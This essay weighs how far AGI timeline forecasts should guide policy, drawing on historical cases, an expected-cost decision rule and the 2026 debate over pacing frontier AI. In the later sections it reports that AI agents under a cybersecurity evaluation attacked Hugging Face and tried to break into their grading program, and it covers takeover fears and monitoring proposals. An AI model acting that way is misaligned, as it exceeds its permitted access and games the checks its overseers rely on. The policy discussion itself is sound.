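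Early enthusiasm can also end in a funding collapse. In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer translating some sixty Russian sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words. One of the researchers predicted practical machine translation within three to five years. In 1966, a committee advising the American agencies that funded this research reported that machines were slower and less accurate than human translators and cost twice as much. The agencies then cut most of their support, as Britain did for AI after the Lighthill report. The committee's report clearly led to the cuts, but the role of the early optimism is less certain. The committee also found no shortage of human translators, so researchers who had promised less might still have lost their funding, or never received it.

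Lost trust is the hardest of these harms to measure. For decades after the 1989 cold fusion announcement, few scientists would risk their reputations on the subject. Google paid about thirty researchers to look again, and in 2019 they reported no sign of cold fusion, so the lost trust probably did little harm in this case. It would do far more harm if repeated false announcements of AGI led people to ignore a real danger.

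### What premature dismissal has cost

In 2008 engineers at Tokyo Electric Power calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could strike the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, whose defences allowed for waves of about six metres. Managers thought the calculation too speculative to act on and asked a professional society to review the method. In March 2011 a wave of about 14 metres overwhelmed the defences and flooded the emergency generators and other electrical equipment. The reactors lost their cooling, and three melted down. Acting in 2008 may not have prevented the accident, since a sea wall might have taken more than three years to build. A Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay damages in 2022, but a higher court reversed the ruling in 2025.

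Schools were unprepared for ChatGPT, although OpenAI's GPT-3 could write a passable essay two years earlier. New York City blocked ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023 and lifted the block in May. The harm to pupils from this lack of preparation is unknown, because nobody measured what they would have learned under a better plan.

The delay in limiting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, led to lasting damage to the ozone layer. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone. Governments agreed on binding international limits only in 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica. CFCs can last a century in the air, so some of those released during the delay are still destroying ozone. But dismissal explains only part of the delay. Waiting also looked reasonable because official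 American estimates of the eventual ozone loss fell from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984.

AI policy has less time to catch up. Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The European Union took more than three years to enact its AI law after first proposing it.

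### Acting early and knowing late

David Collingridge, of Aston University, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why both errors are hard to avoid. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know which harms to prevent. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In his example, an early British royal commission on the motor car thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. When the larger problems became obvious, cities had grown to depend on cars.

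Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could notice quickly and correct easily. He didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. The Collingridge dilemma, as people now call it, is a tendency with exceptions. CFCs were in refrigerators all over the world by 1987, yet the richer countries stopped making most of them within about ten years, because companies had found substitutes.

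A similar problem, the "evidence dilemma", is central to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on which more than 100 independent experts advised. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks is slow to appear. If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. This dilemma arises even if AI stays easy to change, unlike the technologies Collingridge worried about, because companies may replace a model before anyone has finished studying it.

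The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes two partial remedies. Some safety frameworks require particular precautions when new evidence of danger appears, and others require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. The difference matters most when there is little evidence either way, because then the first kind of rule allows a release and the second prevents it.

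Governments can also help reduce the shortage of evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes an account of early ozone research in which the prediction of damage motivated people to look for it. It urges policymakers to actively seek information, because "not enough evidence" can otherwise become a reason for never acting. This is a good argument for requiring companies to report incidents and test results, but a much weaker one for prohibitions.

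### When it is worth preparing

Meteorologists use a simple rule to decide when a forecast justifies taking precautions. Preparing costs C for certain. Not preparing exposes you to a loss L with probability p, so it costs p × L on average. Preparing is therefore worthwhile when

p > C / L

where L includes only the loss that preparing would avoid.

If preparing for AGI costs 1 and avoids a loss of 20, it is worthwhile when the chance of AGI arriving in the relevant period is above 5%. Someone who puts that chance at 10% expects to lose 2 by doing nothing, and someone who puts it at 60% expects to lose 12. Both should prepare, so they have no practical reason to settle their argument about timelines. If preparing costs 8, the threshold rises to 40%, and only the second person should prepare. A more credible forecast could then change what one of them does.

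How well the precaution works matters as much as the probability. If preparing would avoid only half the loss of 20, the first threshold doubles to 10%.

People can also wait for a warning and prepare then. Suppose that AGI is coming and a warning would arrive early enough three times out of four. With preparation at 8, the person who says 60% would pay on average

0.6 × (0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 20) = 6.6

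by waiting, which is less than 8. The person who says 10% would pay 1.1, which is less than the 2 that never preparing costs. Both should now watch for the warning. If it would arrive in time only half the time, however, the first person's cost of waiting rises to 8.4, and she should prepare immediately. False alarms would make waiting more expensive for both of them.

Sarma and colleagues sort public policies by how much they depend on timelines. The first five rows of the table broadly follow their analysis, and the last two add private decisions.

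| Decision | Does it need a credible timeline? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hire public experts who can test AI systems | No | They are useful whenever AGI comes |
| Guard against a model that can help design pathogens | No | Test results can show the danger, if testers have access before release |
| Fund research and training | No | Stopping and starting wastes years of work |
| Support workers who lose their jobs | Partly | Payments can follow job losses, but the system for making them takes years to build |
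| Impose strict safety rules in the near term | Yes | They are expensive if the danger is decades away |
| Fill a data centre with AI chips | Yes | The chips lose most of their value in a few years |
| Stop training radiologists | Yes | Replacing a lost generation of specialists takes a decade |

The third row is open to question. If rapid progress in AI is itself dangerous, public money for AI research may hasten the danger that the safety rules are meant to prevent.

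### Plan for scenarios, or watch adoption?

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to construct scenarios, as defence planners do when they prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also advise governments to choose in advance the signs that would make them reassess their plans, such as AI systems that independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or that automate more than half of AI research.

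Under this plan, a trigger starts a review but doesn't commit anyone to a particular response. Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic "trip wires" because people dispute what crossing a threshold means, and because the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They note that AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated difficult tests without any dramatic change in policy. But that record is also a reason to doubt triggers that only start a review, since officials can easily ignore them. AI might also pass the software trigger's several-week mark before anyone could confirm it, because in 2026 METR considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

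Scenario planning still requires estimates of probability, because an agency with a limited budget has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to prepare for. It also wouldn't help much if the shortest timelines are right. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of their proposed preparations would then come too late.

Narayanan and Kapoor give nearly the opposite advice in AI Snake Oil. They say an announcement of AGI should change nothing about how businesses plan or governments respond. Firms should experiment carefully before giving AI important work, and governments should help people adopt existing AI productively and safely. They think a "Manhattan Project for AGI" would be a mistake because nobody could tell when it had succeeded. They also think restrictions on selling chips to China gain the United States only a few months, which matters little if adoption takes decades.

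This advice would have helped MD Anderson, but it is weaker for dangers that don't depend on adoption. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although no business had adopted the agents to do its work. Recursive self-improvement, for which Narayanan and Kapoor do want early warnings, could also happen inside a company before its customers noticed. Their advice, too, depends on a timeline, because it assumes that economic effects will be slow.

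A well-known weakness of the decision rule is that a large enough loss can justify almost any precaution. If we count human extinction as a loss of a billion and a precaution as a loss of 1, then any probability of extinction above one in a billion is enough. Sarma and colleagues raise this objection to always planning for the worst. Part of the answer is that the precaution has to work. If it lowers a 10% risk by only a millionth of its size, it removes one chance in ten million. Precautions may also have remote but terrible consequences, such as helping a dictatorship take the lead in AI, and nobody can reliably compare two one-in-a-billion chances. The objection is much weaker when the probability is 10%, which is what the median AI researcher gave for human extinction or a similar disaster. If that estimate is roughly right, expensive precautions would be reasonable even for much smaller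 losses.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

The rule treats the probability as fixed, but through reflexivity a forecast can raise or lower its own chance of coming true. Investors who believe AGI is near may pay for the chips that bring it nearer, and lawmakers who believe the same may pass rules that delay it.

Markets sometimes react within hours. On 30 November 2026 Amodei wrote that Claude had sped up Anthropic's efforts to replace outside software with its own. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during trading that day, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). One day's fall can have other causes, but if investors keep reacting this way, these companies will find it harder to raise money and AI may displace them sooner.

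Forecasts can also discourage people from trying to prevent what they fear. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that some people in AI safety expect disaster so soon that they have given up on policy. If enough people give up, good laws will come later and disaster will become more likely.

A successful warning can look like a false alarm. Before 2000, programmers spent years correcting software that stored only the last two digits of the year, and very little went wrong on 1 January. People still argue whether the work prevented a crisis, partly because countries that had done much less also had few failures.

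Suppose there is a 30% chance of an AI disaster if nobody acts, and every ten percentage points in a published forecast prompt enough precautions to lower the true chance by five points. Publishing a forecast of 30% would then lower the chance to 15%. Only a forecast of 20% would be accurate, because publishing it would lower the chance from 30% to 20%. A forecaster can avoid this problem by giving separate probabilities for different policies. Sarma and colleagues recommend this too, though their reason is that officials can't tell from a single probability whether their actions would change it. But governments will follow only one policy, so nobody can check the forecasts for the others.

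### The 2026 debate over pacing AI

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies building the most advanced AI signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They said it was hard to predict how much automated AI research would speed up progress. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, and didn't call for an immediate one. People with quite different timelines could sign this, because developing the tools would mean giving up much less than slowing down would.

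On 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had tried to break into the program that graded them. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. Slowing down had made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling stronger ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

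Neither of his reasons depends on whether any system is AGI, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the label isn't a useful guide to action. But both concern events inside AI companies, and a government that watched only adoption would have noticed those events late.

Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries coordinate, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown but thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown,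 saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Chinese state media saw it as an attempt to hold China back.

By November, American lawmakers were also proposing rules. Hashim and colleagues describe Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI companies, and a revised federal bill that would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Companies that wanted to slow down together without waiting for a law had to consider competition law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) offered them legal advice.

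In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles, including risk assessments, outside audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed by at least six weeks the pretraining of its next model, when the model learns from an enormous body of data. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and bring its behaviour closer to what its developers intend. After training any model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Mynavi News reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

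Suppose a company finishes a better model every 90 days, and work on each model has to wait for the last. Adding a 14-day wait to each cycle would slow progress by about 13%, and adding 60 to 90 days would slow it by 40 to 50%. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with the previous model.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay and that the company's products kept coming out on schedule. But it accepts that something was probably postponed, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its share prospectus in October, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence about what investors thought of the delay.

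OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Developers could relax these limits as safety methods improve. Companies would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity would be a more exact trigger than "AGI", but a model's skill at predicting text doesn't directly show how dangerous it is.

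OpenAI also said that its pause in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other companies were following similar standards. Suppose a company loses 8 by waiting alone, mostly in customers who go to rivals, but only 2 if everybody waits, and that in both cases waiting avoids a loss of 20 if the danger is real. Under the decision rule, the company should wait alone only if it puts the danger above 40%, but should support a law that binds everyone if it puts the danger above 10%. Waiting alone would probably avoid less of the loss, which would widen the gap between the two thresholds. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a law and still do little by itself, although an insincere company would behave the same way.

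Some critics think Amodei's plan is much too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable". A more credible date for AGI wouldn't settle this dispute, because the two men disagree about how long it will take to learn to control such systems. Trump objects to the consequences of slowing down, which he thinks would include losing the race.

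The companies and the White House have found it easier to agree on less demanding measures. On 3 December, officials met six companies that had signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of its models, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by the end of January.
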